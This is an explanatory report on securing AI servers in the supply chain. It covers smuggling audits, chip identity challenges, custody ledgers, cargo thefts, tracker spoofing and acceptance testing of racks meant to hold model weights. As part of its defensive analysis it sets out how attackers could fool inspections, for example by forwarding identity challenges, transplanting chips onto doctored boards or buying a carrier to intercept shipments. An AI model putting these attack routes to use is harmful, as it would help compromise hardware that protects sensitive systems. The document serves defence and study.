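The alleged dummies did not work, so an inspector could have exposed one by switching it on. Smugglers could instead have used cheap working servers and changed the serial numbers that software reports, as some reportedly had by 2024. Reliably detecting those servers would require a challenge to the chip that verifies its identity.

A substitute server with a network connection could still pass the challenge by forwarding it to the genuine server in China and returning that server's answer. The inspector therefore has to disconnect the server being inspected from the network and plug the laptop directly into it.

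| Inspector's check | Non-working dummy | Working substitute with altered serial number | Working substitute that forwards challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the label | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Switch the server on | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Read the serial number through software | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Challenge the chip over the network | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Challenge the chip directly, network disconnected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed, unless it has a hidden radio link |

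The inspector could detect dummy servers without testing thousands of machines. If all of them are dummies, one test is enough. If half are, a random sample of seven has a 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99 percent, chance of including at least one dummy. The inspector has to choose the servers, because a dishonest host would offer the genuine ones.

A warehouse may not have the power or cooling to run an AI server. The inspector could move the chosen servers to a test bench elsewhere, but that would take time, and the host might object.

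Challenges would also have made the absent auditor's photographs useless. Supermicro's headquarters could have sent its own random numbers and required a valid response for each server. The conspirators might still have obtained the responses from the real servers in China, so the company would have needed an honest person in the warehouse as well.

### Checks tightened since the indictment

Supermicro appointed an acting chief compliance officer and advertised for more export-compliance staff, according to The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026). The company has also announced other changes to its procedures but hasn't described them in detail, so it is hard to tell whether its auditors now check more than labels.

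NVIDIA reportedly cut its list of approved customers in Asia and sent inspectors to visit them (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Chen (2026) connected the stricter checks to the Supermicro investigations (*Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that non-U.S. cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and NVIDIA plans physical inspections after delivery (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

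Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service NVIDIA operates. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but that its cryptographic identity check covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The indictment names the Blackwell B200 as well as the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, so the new requirement would give NVIDIA weaker evidence about those two models. NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

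The software also cannot report on a server that is switched off in a crate. Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, which would have explained the lack of reports. NVIDIA would have to set a date by which each GPU must come online, and then investigate the ones that don't.

Counting GPUs is a poor substitute for challenging each one to prove its identity, because a warehouse full of dummies can also produce the right total. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected diversion, by saying that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The count is reassuring if it included an identity check on each GPU.

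### Microsoft's Project Odyssey

Microsoft's Project Odyssey tracks chip identities from the factory into the company's own data centers. Its main purpose is to catch substitutions on the way to the buyer, which is closer to an AI developer's problem than export enforcement is. Microsoft uses it with two kinds of root-of-trust device, TPMs and its own Cerberus.

The process starts at the chip factory, where each device's identity is extracted and recorded. Suppliers then upload signed lists of these identities to what Microsoft calls a provenance database. A separate service, Azure confidential ledger, protects the database against later changes.

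As workers build the devices into components, then into blades (removable servers) and racks, each company can check the identities against the database. Lenovo does this in its component factories and where it assembles complete systems, and adds its own data.

The racks then travel to Microsoft's data centers, where staff check them for signs of tampering in transit. A server must pass attestation before it runs customers' work, and Microsoft can verify its root-of-trust identity again at that point. The server repeats attestation periodically while in use. If someone has replaced a blade or motherboard without authorization, Microsoft expects the check to reveal it, and staff can then remove the server and investigate.

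This is much better than scanning labels, because a copied label doesn't help a substitute pass. However, Microsoft's published account of the design is promotional and includes no figures for how many servers the system covers, how many swaps it has caught or how often it raises false alarms.

### What a custody ledger can prove

A tamper-evident ledger lets users add entries and makes any later change to them detectable. The simplest kind chains its entries by hashing, as a TPM chains its measurements, so the ledger's current hash depends on every entry so far.

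Suppose a supplier enters the key of a motherboard's chip in the ledger on Monday, and the buyer saves a copy of the ledger's value on Wednesday. If somebody replaces Monday's key with another chip's key on Friday, anyone who recomputes the values from Monday onward will get a value for Wednesday that doesn't match the buyer's copy. This works only if the attacker can't change the buyer's copy, because an attacker who controls every copy could rewrite the whole ledger consistently. Microsoft runs its ledger inside protected areas of processors, called enclaves, partly to guard against its own most privileged operators.

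A ledger can therefore prove that nobody has altered an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true. If suppliers sign their entries, it also shows whose key signed each one. If Company-1 had recorded its August 2025 audit in such a ledger, the ledger would have permanently preserved a false record, because the servers were not there.

Project Odyssey is less exposed to false entries than a ledger of locations, because it compares its entries with live chips. If a supplier enters a wrong key by mistake, the genuine server fails its next check and somebody looks into it. An extra entry is more dangerous. A dishonest employee could add the key of a chip on a doctored motherboard to the day's list, and every later check would accept that motherboard as genuine.

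A buyer could catch some extra entries by comparing totals. If a supplier uploads 10,001 keys for an order of 10,000 motherboards, one key is unaccounted for. The comparison fails if the employee also leaves out a genuine key and removes its motherboard from the shipment.

The ledger is still useful after someone discovers a false entry, because the supplier cannot quietly correct the list or backdate a different one, and investigators can look for other entries signed with the same key around the same time.

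### A genuine chip on an altered board

A correct response to a challenge proves nothing about the parts around the chip. An intruder can open a compute tray and solder an implant to the motherboard without altering the root of trust. The tray will still pass the check because the chip still holds its key and the ledger entry is still true.

An intruder could also move the chip. Microsoft expects to detect a swapped motherboard because the new one would have a different chip, but an intruder could unsolder the genuine chip and mount it on a doctored motherboard, which would then have the original identity. This takes skill and may leave marks, but an intruder with a state's resources could practise on identical hardware.

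Attestation makes both attacks harder because the chip also has to report the expected firmware. But if the TPM is a separate chip, an implant on the wires between it and the processor could send it measurements of clean firmware while the server runs something else. Building the root of trust into the processor removes those wires, and an intruder would then have to move the whole processor to transplant the identity.

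Buyers can also ask for more identities per tray. If the processors, GPUs and network cards all have keys, and a platform certificate lists them together, a substitute tray needs every one of those parts to match the certificate. This check does not verify the voltage regulators, connectors or bare circuit board, which have no keys. The battery-free cover that Immler and colleagues developed would indirectly tie a key to whatever parts it encloses.

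## Freight security and location tracking

Freight security covers servers while they are in other companies' trucks and warehouses. Buyers mostly check seals, certificates and chip identities later, when the servers arrive. The freight industry designed its security measures to prevent theft, but in 2026 thieves repeatedly got past them and stole data center equipment.

### How shippers protect a valuable load

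A shipper often hires a broker, who finds a trucking company (the carrier) to move the goods. Someone should first check the carrier's federal registration number, insurance and record. The carrier should vet its drivers and tell the loading dock who is coming and in which truck. According to Fixed Intel, the FBI urges companies to keep detailed records of vehicles and drivers and to verify every shipment request through a second channel. For example, a dock worker who calls the carrier on a number already on file may learn that it never accepted the job.

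Workers then seal the trailer, and the driver follows an agreed route with planned stops. The drive from Oakland, California, to Fort Worth, Texas, is about 1,700 miles, or 31 hours at 55 miles per hour. US rules require a 10-hour rest after 11 hours of driving, so a lone driver must make two long stops. Two drivers taking turns can avoid most of this delay. A monitoring center tracks the truck and calls the driver or the police if it leaves the route. An escort car may also follow the most valuable loads.

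The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group, publishes security standards for warehouses, trucking and truck parking. Auditors can certify companies against these standards, so a buyer can require certification in a contract instead of writing its own rules. But the standards are designed to prevent theft, and a carrier that meets them has not necessarily shown that it can stop someone from briefly opening a crate and closing it again.

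Large shippers add their own measures. Amazon's *Protecting cargo networks from organized retail crime* lists carrier screening, driver identity checks, live location data, cameras and sensors. It also describes a federal case in which members of a criminal group allegedly enrolled with Amazon as carriers, accepted routes, then left the routes and took the goods.

Many valuable loads get far less protection. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) notes that computer shipments worth several million dollars frequently travel as ordinary dry freight. According to HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist*, a truck brought $15 million worth of electronics, mainly AMD chips and Apple products, to a small carrier's unfenced, unguarded lot in Reno, Nevada, in July 2025. The staff had gone home, so nobody was there to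 receive the load. Thieves hitched the trailer to their own truck, and nobody noticed until morning.

### The thefts of 2026

NBC News reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million worth of data center equipment since June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. CargoNet, Verisk's cargo-theft database, covers all kinds of goods. It recorded 677 incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. A few multimillion-dollar thefts caused much of the increase.

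Loss estimates change as reports come in. In early July, Verisk put losses for the first half of the year at more than $359 million. Adding its later second-quarter estimate to the $131.58 million reported for the first quarter in Truck News' *CargoNet observes thefts declining in Q1, but it's not the full story* gives about $436 million. AI equipment is still a small part of cargo theft, according to FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom*.

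Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring, has counted 111 thefts of AI equipment in the United States since 2023. Blueconomy's *L'IA viaggia sui camion* reports that Overhaul estimates losses of more than $150 million between June 2025 and June 2026, and that thieves used fraud rather than force in 92 percent of cases. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* quotes Overhaul as saying that losses above $30 million occur weekly. That would be more than $1.5 billion a year, ten times the company's own estimate, so the weekly figure can't be right as stated.

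#### Rammed escorts

WIRED and NBC News each described two thefts in which a car hit the truck's escort vehicle and the truck drove on without it. In Dave and Marshall's WIRED report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026), one driver rear-ended an escort and fled, and another car sent an escort into a spin. The loads in NBC's two cases were $13 million of server equipment bound for Fayetteville, Georgia, and about $10 million of rack components going from California to Texas.

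These may be the same two thefts. Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now investigates cargo crime, was a source for both reports, and Overhaul also mentions two rammings in June. But WIRED reports that both trucks were heading from Silicon Valley to Southern California, which doesn't match a delivery to Georgia or Texas. WIRED also describes the escorts as private security guards, while NBC says those with the Georgia load included off-duty police officers. Tom's Hardware places the $13 million theft around the Mojave Desert, so WIRED's source may have confused where the trucks disappeared with their destination.

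WIRED could not confirm the incidents with five law enforcement agencies. Two other freight-security specialists had heard of such attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. Investigators believe the truck drivers were complicit, and both carriers' registration numbers had recently changed hands. If they are right, the escorts were guarding the trucks against outsiders while the drivers were working with the thieves.

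#### Borrowed and bought identities

Most thieves steal freight without a collision by impersonating a real company. They get into its email or freight-marketplace account, accept jobs in its name, and send an accomplice with false identity papers. They may also subcontract the trip to an honest driver, who would pass a background check. Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* quotes an analyst who says some drivers have no idea they are taking part in a crime.

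A thief with access to the right account can also change the delivery address after a legitimate carrier has picked up the load. Verisk points out that this bypasses controls that cover only carrier selection. In the second quarter, fictitious pickups fell only from 165 to 158, while incidents classified as theft fell from 488 to 378.

Relying on a carrier's clean record has limits, because some criminals buy a legitimate carrier along with its registration and reputation. Verisk recorded fewer thefts of this type in the second quarter. A previously trusted carrier also stole a $60,000 shipment, in a case raised at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing.

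#### The missing pallets from Oakland

On August 29, 2026, a truck with a food transportation company's logo arrived on schedule in Oakland to collect six pallets of NVIDIA hardware for Fort Worth. It stopped several times on its way south, for hours at a time, and police could not trace it beyond San Bernardino County. The buyers did not notice until early September that nothing had been delivered, according to RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026). The police received a report on September 13 and had announced no arrests by early November (Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026)).

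Police have not confirmed the reported value of $11.4 million, identified the products or said whether the carrier was an impostor. The truck's long stops did not prompt anyone to intercept it. If a buyer expects a server on Monday but doesn't ask about it until Thursday, an intruder also has three days to tamper with it.

### Location trackers and false positions

A typical tracker calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals, such as those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), and reports it over the mobile network. Jamming drowns out radio signals, so the reports stop or contain no position. Spoofing produces a false position, which can be worse because the truck still appears to be on its route.

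Thieves have access to both jamming and spoofing. Police who raided the home of two accused ringleaders of a California theft crew in 2022 found radio jammers, according to SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025). In the Texas case that NBC described, a tracking app was following the load, but investigators found that someone had apparently spoofed its coordinates.

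"Spoofed" could mean that someone imitated the satellite signals or fed false coordinates to the application. The difference matters to a buyer choosing a second tracker, because imitated signals might also fool a GPS device hidden in the cargo. False coordinates entered on a driver's phone would not affect that device, so the phone and the device would report different positions.

Tracking has also helped police find stolen freight. In June 2026 a GPS tracker in a stolen trailer led police to a truck yard near Chicago, even though someone had swapped the license plate. The trailer held about $300,000 worth of copper wire, and police found another trailer there with $1 million worth of data center equipment (Kundu, in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*). In an earlier rail theft, trackers in the shipment led to 11 arrests and the recovery of some of the goods,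 according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. Knowing where thieves took the goods is less useful to a buyer who gets them back and needs to know whether anyone has altered them.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also used trackers to combat the smuggling of AI servers. This suggests investigators consider tracking useful even when the recipient wants to hide where the goods are going.

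The trackers inside servers are also a warning, because somebody had to open the servers to install them, either at the factory with the manufacturer's cooperation or later on the route. If it happened on the route, outsiders opened and reclosed a shipment that then continued toward its buyer. The report does not establish that anyone installed trackers without the manufacturers' help. The NSA newsletter is stronger evidence that a state can open and reclose a shipment in transit.

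A buyer that wants its own tracker should attach it to the crate or pallet. A tracker inside the server would be one more radio device that an inspector has to distinguish from an implant. If there is a good reason to put one there, the component list should include the tracker.

### What the thefts suggest about a state

A thief needs control of the truck only once, and the theft can succeed even if the escort has called the police and the buyer knows the load is gone. In an interdiction, where an attacker intercepts a server to tamper with it, the attacker must also get the server to the right dock, with any delay short enough to explain.

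The 2026 thefts show that criminals could gain control of valuable loads, including some with escorts and tracking. A state presumably could too. But the thieves kept the goods, so the thefts do not show that anyone could alter a server and deliver it without the buyer noticing. They also do not show how often a state would succeed, because nobody has published the number of failed attempts.

The violent methods would be of little use to a state, because ramming an escort guarantees an investigation and any server that later turned up would go straight to a laboratory. The identity frauds are more worrying. A state could buy a small carrier, deliver every load honestly for several years and wait for the shipment it wanted. The carrier would pass vetting, and the custody record would name it correctly.

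Thieves' knowledge of shipments also matters. The California crew allegedly took $7 million worth of NVIDIA chips from a warehouse the day before they were due at a Supermicro facility. Other thieves know much less. In September 2026, somebody stole two trailers from Fremont, California, at least one with NVIDIA branding, that held about 40,000 pounds of sand. Infobae's *Un camión con USD 11,4 millones en equipos de Nvidia desapareció* (2026) describes the sand as a simulated load for testing. A state with access to a broker's email would probably choose its targets better, and unmarked trailers would not stop it.

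In one ordinary fraud that comes closer to interdiction, thieves use a forged carrier identity to collect a shipment, remove part of it and deliver the rest. They change the unit count, weight and seal numbers on the bill of lading, which travels with the freight, and the receiver signs for what arrives. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, this can go undetected for months. The fraud shows that receivers will accept a load that an unauthorized person has opened if the paperwork matches what is in the trailer. Receivers would have a good chance of catching the change if the shipper sent them the original count and seal numbers separately.

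Altering a server without leaving marks is much harder than removing a few boxes, so this fraud is only partial evidence of what a state could do. But a state may have plenty of time. A lone driver would take about 51 hours to get from Oakland to Fort Worth, including two 10-hour rests. An intruder with the driver's help could work during a rest without delaying the trip. A two-hour delay would add only 4 percent to the trip, and traffic could easily explain it.

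### Continuous monitoring

A position report shows where the crate is only if the tracker is still with it. A tracker bolted to the truck will continue along the planned route after someone has moved the crate to another vehicle. Tracking each pallet makes it harder to move a crate undetected. Overhaul has promoted an insurance scheme that combines pallet-level tracking with cover of up to $75 million, according to Blueconomy.

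Other sensors can record what happens to the crate between one position report and the next.

| Monitoring device | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tracker on the crate | The crate leaves its route or stops | Jamming, false positions, removal from the crate |
| Second location source, such as mobile phone masts | The GPS position is false | Poor coverage, or a jammer that blocks both |
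| Door sensor | When someone opened the trailer | Lawful openings look the same as unlawful ones |
| Light sensor inside the crate | When someone opened the crate | An intruder may work in darkness |
| Camera | Who opened it and what they did | Blocked view, poor light, footage controlled by the carrier |

The two location sources have to be independent in practice. A GPS receiver and a phone-mast locator in the same box share a battery and can be lost together. Separate trackers in the truck and the crate are better, especially if different companies operate them. If the truck's tracker reports a highway in Arizona and the crate's reports a warehouse in California, the monitoring center knows that at least one is wrong.

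Missing messages are harder to interpret. Suppose a crate sends a message every ten minutes for two days, 288 in all, and one in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason. The chance of at least one missing message is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25 percent. If the failures are independent, waiting for three missed messages in a row would remove nearly all the false alarms. But it would give an intruder almost 30 minutes without an alarm, about as long as NSA engineers estimated it took to install a Soviet implant in a typewriter. Real failures also cluster in tunnels and remote areas, so three in a row would be more common than this calculation suggests.

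A sensor that stores its readings can fill many of these gaps. Jamming blocks its messages, but the device still records light, movement and door openings, and the buyer can read the record on arrival. The device should sign the record with a key that the carrier cannot access. Otherwise someone with access to the device could forge a record of an uneventful trip.

Cameras have similar limits. At São Paulo's Guarulhos airport, a camera reportedly recorded two forklift operators removing pallets of NVIDIA graphics cards from a warehouse. Police suspect that another employee, who checked and released goods, helped them get past the electronic controls (Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*). The footage helped afterward, but nobody stopped the pallets from leaving. Photos from drivers are even less reliable, because thieves already send AI-generated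 pictures of broken-down trucks to explain delays, according to Keith Lewis of CargoNet.

Monitoring can also help an attacker. FleetOwner's *Clark* warns that criminals who break into a truck's onboard systems can learn its route, its cargo and the driver's credentials. The buyer should therefore limit who can see live positions and keep descriptions of the crates' contents out of the tracking system.

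Someone also has to respond to tracking alerts and signs of trouble on the road. After the rammings, some escort companies began telling their drivers to call 911 as soon as they suspect that someone is following them, according to TechSpot. A monitoring center concerned only with theft has little reason to pursue an alert once the truck is moving again. But a buyer worried about implants should record any unexplained stop or gap in tracking as a custody break, even if every crate arrives on time, and have someone examine the trays before they go into a rack.

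## Acceptance testing and secure staging

An acceptance test is the set of checks that a delivered device must pass before the buyer puts it into use. Buyers carry it out in a staging area, a controlled space where they hold, check and prepare equipment before installation. For an AI server, this is the last chance to find an implant with little disruption. The server has never held model weights, so an alarm causes only a delay. Once the server is running, inspecting it means taking it out of service, and an implant may already have exposed the weights.

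When a rack arrives, staff might check the crate and its seals at the loading dock, move the rack to the staging area and start it on an isolated network. They would then check its identity and parts electronically, open trays for physical inspection, reinstall the firmware and release the rack to the data hall. Government guides cover the electronic checks in detail. Published results on physical inspection come mostly from academic laboratories, which tested small numbers of boards.

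### Receipt and quarantine

Two employees should meet the truck, inspect and photograph the seals before cutting them, and read the stored data from any light or door sensors. If they find a custody break, inspectors later open every tray instead of a sample.

The rack should stay off the buyer's ordinary network during acceptance testing. The NSA advises running the test on an isolated network, because a compromised device could attack whatever it connects to. Boyens and colleagues also recommend a quarantine network.

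Isolation also lets staff see what the rack tries to contact. Boyens and colleagues describe a fictional company that replaces its servers in a hurry, working nights and weekends with the reseller's technicians. The new servers are 25 percent slower than the old ones and send traffic to foreign addresses where the company has no business. By the time anyone investigates, the attackers have taken the company's data. If the company had first put the servers on a quarantine network, where they had no reason to contact the outside world, staff could have noticed that traffic before installation.

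A server that sends no suspicious traffic during quarantine may still contain an implant. The 2010 NSA newsletter described a beacon that first made contact after several months, much longer than a rack would stay in quarantine. The implant in the Ledger wallets communicated over the mobile network, and staff who monitored only the network cables would miss such traffic. They also need to check for radio signals, preferably in a room shielded from outside signals.

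### The staging room and who may enter it

Technicians open trays in the staging area, so an intruder there would have tools at hand and could open a server without looking out of place. The US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence material, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 and its technical standards, are a useful model. Thiergart and colleagues adapt them for "Red Zones", the parts of a facility where equipment may process protected model weights. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

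A rack on an inspection bench is in the open, so the five-minute response limit suits it better. Guards who arrive that quickly would probably interrupt a job like installing a Soviet typewriter implant, which took half an hour. A 15-minute response leaves less margin against a crew that has practiced on the same model of tray.

Thiergart and colleagues use "staging area" for a place that holds incoming data until it passes screening, and they do not describe an equivalent room for servers. Such a room should probably have the walls and entry rules of a Red Zone but be outside it, so that an untested server, which may have been altered to include a hidden radio or microphone, is kept away from equipment that handles weights.

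The SL5 Standard allows only people with the highest of its five levels of vetting to enter a Red Zone unescorted, and requires two of them to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendor technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the organization logs everything they do. The same rules would suit a staging area, but an escort adds little without knowing what the technician is supposed to be doing, so the escort should have the work order, with a list of the parts the technician may touch.

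A two-person rule fails if both people work for the attacker. NIST's guidance on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The buyer could also assign pairs shortly before each shift, so that a dishonest inspector can't count on working with an accomplice.

### The NSA's electronic checks

In its 2023 guide for servers, laptops and desktop computers, the NSA sets three conditions for accepting a device:

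- Secure Boot is on. With this setting, the main firmware starts only software that has an accepted digital signature.
- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is enabled and active.
- The platform certificate is valid and matches the components in the device.

The receiving department treats a device that fails acceptance testing as defective and returns it. The NSA advises buyers to write this condition into the purchase contract so that the seller can't refuse the return.

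Returning a device that fails acceptance testing makes sense if it is counterfeit or has the wrong configuration. If the buyer suspects an implant, returning the device is a bad idea because it sends the evidence to people who may have planted it and shows them which check detected it. AI server buyers should have contracts that let them keep a suspicious device and have a laboratory take it apart. Many failed checks will have innocent causes, such as a reseller replacing a network card and forgetting to issue a delta certificate, and staff can resolve those without a return.

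The NSA suggests starting with a pilot program. The buyer may have to check a random subset of devices until it can fully automate the test, but after that it should check every device on delivery. That is a reasonable goal for a rack, because staff can run the same test on all 18 compute trays.

A tray that meets all three conditions may still contain an extra chip, because a check against a component list can miss a chip that doesn't identify itself. The conditions also don't establish that the firmware is clean. If an intruder has altered the firmware that enforces Secure Boot, the setting may still appear to be on. Signed lists of approved firmware hashes would help. The NSA also had hopes for SPDM, a protocol that lets drives, memory and network cards authenticate themselves, but in 2023 it counted SPDM, too, as future technology.

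### The NIST demonstration

In a NIST project, Boyens and colleagues worked with manufacturers to test this kind of process, first on laptops and then on servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel. They also attached three Seagate hard drives to the Intel server.

The project had three scenarios. In the first, a manufacturer or another trusted party creates a signed record of the device. In the second, an administrator receives a device through an unverifiable channel and tests it before use. The third covers monitoring once the device is in service.

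For the acceptance test, the administrator checks the device against its platform certificate. If they match, the device goes into the company's inventory under a unique identifier. The team started most of the machines from its own operating system, loaded over the network, so the check on those machines relied on their firmware but not on their preinstalled operating systems.

Dell's tool can run such a check without an internet connection, which suits an isolated staging area. The tool verifies the certificate's signature and challenges the server's management controller to prove that it holds the matching private key. If either step fails, the tool reports a failure without comparing any parts, because a list of unknown origin isn't a reliable reference. If both succeed, it compares the server's parts with the factory list and reports each missing or swapped part as a mismatch.

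Each Seagate drive proved its identity by signing a fresh challenge with its private key, then signed a report of its firmware hashes. The team checked the hashes against reference values it had received for the project. A buyer would need the manufacturer to publish such values, because a signed hash is of little use without a reference value to compare it with.

When the team gave Intel's software another computer's data file or the wrong platform certificate, it correctly rejected the machine. The monitoring system also detected a swapped component, but the team had simulated that swap on a virtual machine. Removing the cover of an HP laptop disabled it until an administrator unlocked it.

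These results show that the tools can work together and catch simple mismatches, but not how often they would catch a skilled attacker. Boyens and colleagues state that the work was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker. They excluded any protection that the customer cannot verify electronically, so the project did not cover a soldered chip that provides no electronic identification. They also excluded changes to the operating system. Some of the software was a proof of concept, and for the Dell and HP laptops the team used an NSA tool that the agency did not intend for production use.

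The hardware included no AI accelerators. A buyer of GPU racks can use the same method but would have to ask its suppliers which GPUs, switches and power shelves the certificates cover.

### Weighing, photographs and X-rays

Physical inspection is meant to find tampering that electronic checks cannot detect. Most methods compare the delivered tray with a reference that the buyer trusts, usually another tray of the same model. The buyer could obtain this reference tray through a different distributor, under another company's name, and have specialists take it apart. However, if the manufacturer put an implant in every unit, the comparison will show no difference because the reference has the implant too.

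Weighing is the quickest method and doesn't require opening the tray, but genuine trays differ in weight. Suppose a tray weighs 30 kilograms and genuine trays differ by up to 20 grams. A scale could then reveal an added 100-gram battery but not a 1-gram circuit. Weighing parts separately works better, because a 150-gram network card might vary by only half a gram. No scale will detect altered firmware, and an intruder can remove material to offset an implant's weight.

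For an optical comparison, staff photograph both sides of each board, align the photos with those of the reference, and look for differences. This can reveal an added chip, a missing part or fresh solder. For *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) bought counterfeit Intel network cards that had the same layout as genuine ones. A careful inspector could still recognize them because one part lacked the embossed word "Delta" and some of the surrounding circuitry looked different.

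Photographs don't always show that parts differ. The same team also bought Arduino Uno boards, small hobbyist computers, from the maker Elegoo. The boards came from two batches with different electrical properties, but nobody could tell the batches apart by eye. In a compute tray, the metal plates that cool the processors also hide much of the board. Inspectors have to remove the plates to see underneath, which takes time and may damage the tray.

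X-rays pass through plastic packages and can reveal hidden chips, wires and solder joints. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) calls X-ray imaging valuable for finding security problems in circuit boards and cites work on analyzing the images automatically. The 1978 inspection of the Moscow typewriters failed because it covered only some parts, so a buyer should image the entire tray, including connectors and power parts. Thick copper cooling plates absorb X-rays, so they may have to come off for this test too.

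A change inside a chip is much harder to find. A laboratory can look for one by removing the chip's package, imaging the circuits and comparing the images with those of a trusted chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls this expensive and slow. It also says that changes to the dopant, material added in small quantities to control how a transistor behaves, are extremely difficult to find in large modern chips. Some imaging destroys the chip, so the buyer can test only a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. X-ray methods can image a chip's wiring in three dimensions without destroying it, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) quotes an assessment that they are still at an early stage.

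### Measuring a board's impedance

Electrical measurement can find some changes to a board that a camera misses. Every chip on the board gets its power through a network of copper layers, regulators and capacitors. The network's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency. An added chip that draws power from the board becomes part of the network and changes its impedance.

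An instrument called a vector network analyzer sends signals into the network at many frequencies and measures what comes back. At low frequencies the result mostly reflects the regulator and other parts on the board. At very high frequencies it reflects the chip and the layer on which the chip sits, as *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains. The impedance curve has peaks and dips at resonance frequencies, which for a simple circuit follow

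f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. If an implant raises the capacitance by 1 percent and leaves the inductance alone, the resonance frequency falls by about 0.5 percent. A resonance at 234 MHz would move by a little over 1 MHz.

Zhu and colleagues measured boards with the power off, using the analyzer and probes that cost about $20 each to make. They treated a board as suspicious if its curves differed from those of genuine boards by more than genuine boards normally differ from one another.

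| Boards tested | Difference to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 boards of the team's own design | Added microcontroller or resistor | All changes detected, no false alarms |
| 5 genuine and 5 altered Arduino Due boards | Small added circuits | All 5 detected, no false alarms |
| 3 original and 2 altered PYNQ-Z1 boards | Recycled main chip | Both detected, no false alarms |
| 3 original and 2 altered PYNQ-Z2 boards | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
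| 4 and 3 PC motherboards from two production lines | A different model of one transistor | The two groups separated completely |
| 3 genuine and 3 counterfeit Intel network cards | Cheaper parts | All 3 detected, no false alarms |
| 13 official and 26 other Arduino Uno boards | Same layout, different makers | All 26 detected, no false alarms |

The team could identify the counterfeit network cards even when the cards were plugged into a motherboard and the probe touched only the motherboard. Inspectors might therefore be able to check some server parts without removing them from a tray.

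These samples are too small to establish a detection rate. If the method missed 45 percent of altered Arduino Due boards, it would still have a 5 percent chance of catching five out of five, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. For the 26 other Arduino Uno boards, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 11 percent. Those boards also came from different manufacturers, so they probably differed from the official ones in more ways than a board with one added chip would.

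#### False alarms from genuine boards

All seven PC motherboards were legitimate products. The team treated the boards from one production line as counterfeit to test whether the method could detect a single different transistor, and it could. In a staging area, the same sensitivity would cause false alarms if the buyer had reference boards from only one line, because the method would flag every board from the other.

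The PYNQ-Z2 result has a similar cause. The genuine boards had main chips from different weeks of 2020, and some differed from one another more than from a board with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues say that modeling each batch separately would have avoided the errors. For the Arduino Uno boards, four known examples from each of four groups were enough to classify the rest correctly. A buyer would have to collect references for every revision of a tray and ask the manufacturer to announce part changes in advance.

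Another approach would be to measure each board at the factory and compare it with itself on arrival, so that differences between batches would no longer matter. One of the team's results suggests this might work well. After technicians removed and resoldered the main chips on the PYNQ-Z1 boards, the boards' scores against their own earlier measurements were 2.7 to 11.4, far below a possible alarm threshold of 100. Nobody has shown that the readings would stay as stable after a long journey by truck and plane. The buyer would also need someone trustworthy at the factory to take the first measurement, and any implant already in the board would become part of the reference.

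The low scores also suggest that the test with a threshold of 100 would probably not detect an intruder removing a memory chip, changing its contents and soldering it back.

#### Boards without a trusted reference

In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to do without a reference board, because a buyer may not trust any factory to make one. They simulated the board from its design files and compared the simulation with measurements. Their test board had places for 242 components. They imitated tampering by adding up to nine capacitors in stages, then scored the difference between each measurement and each simulation.

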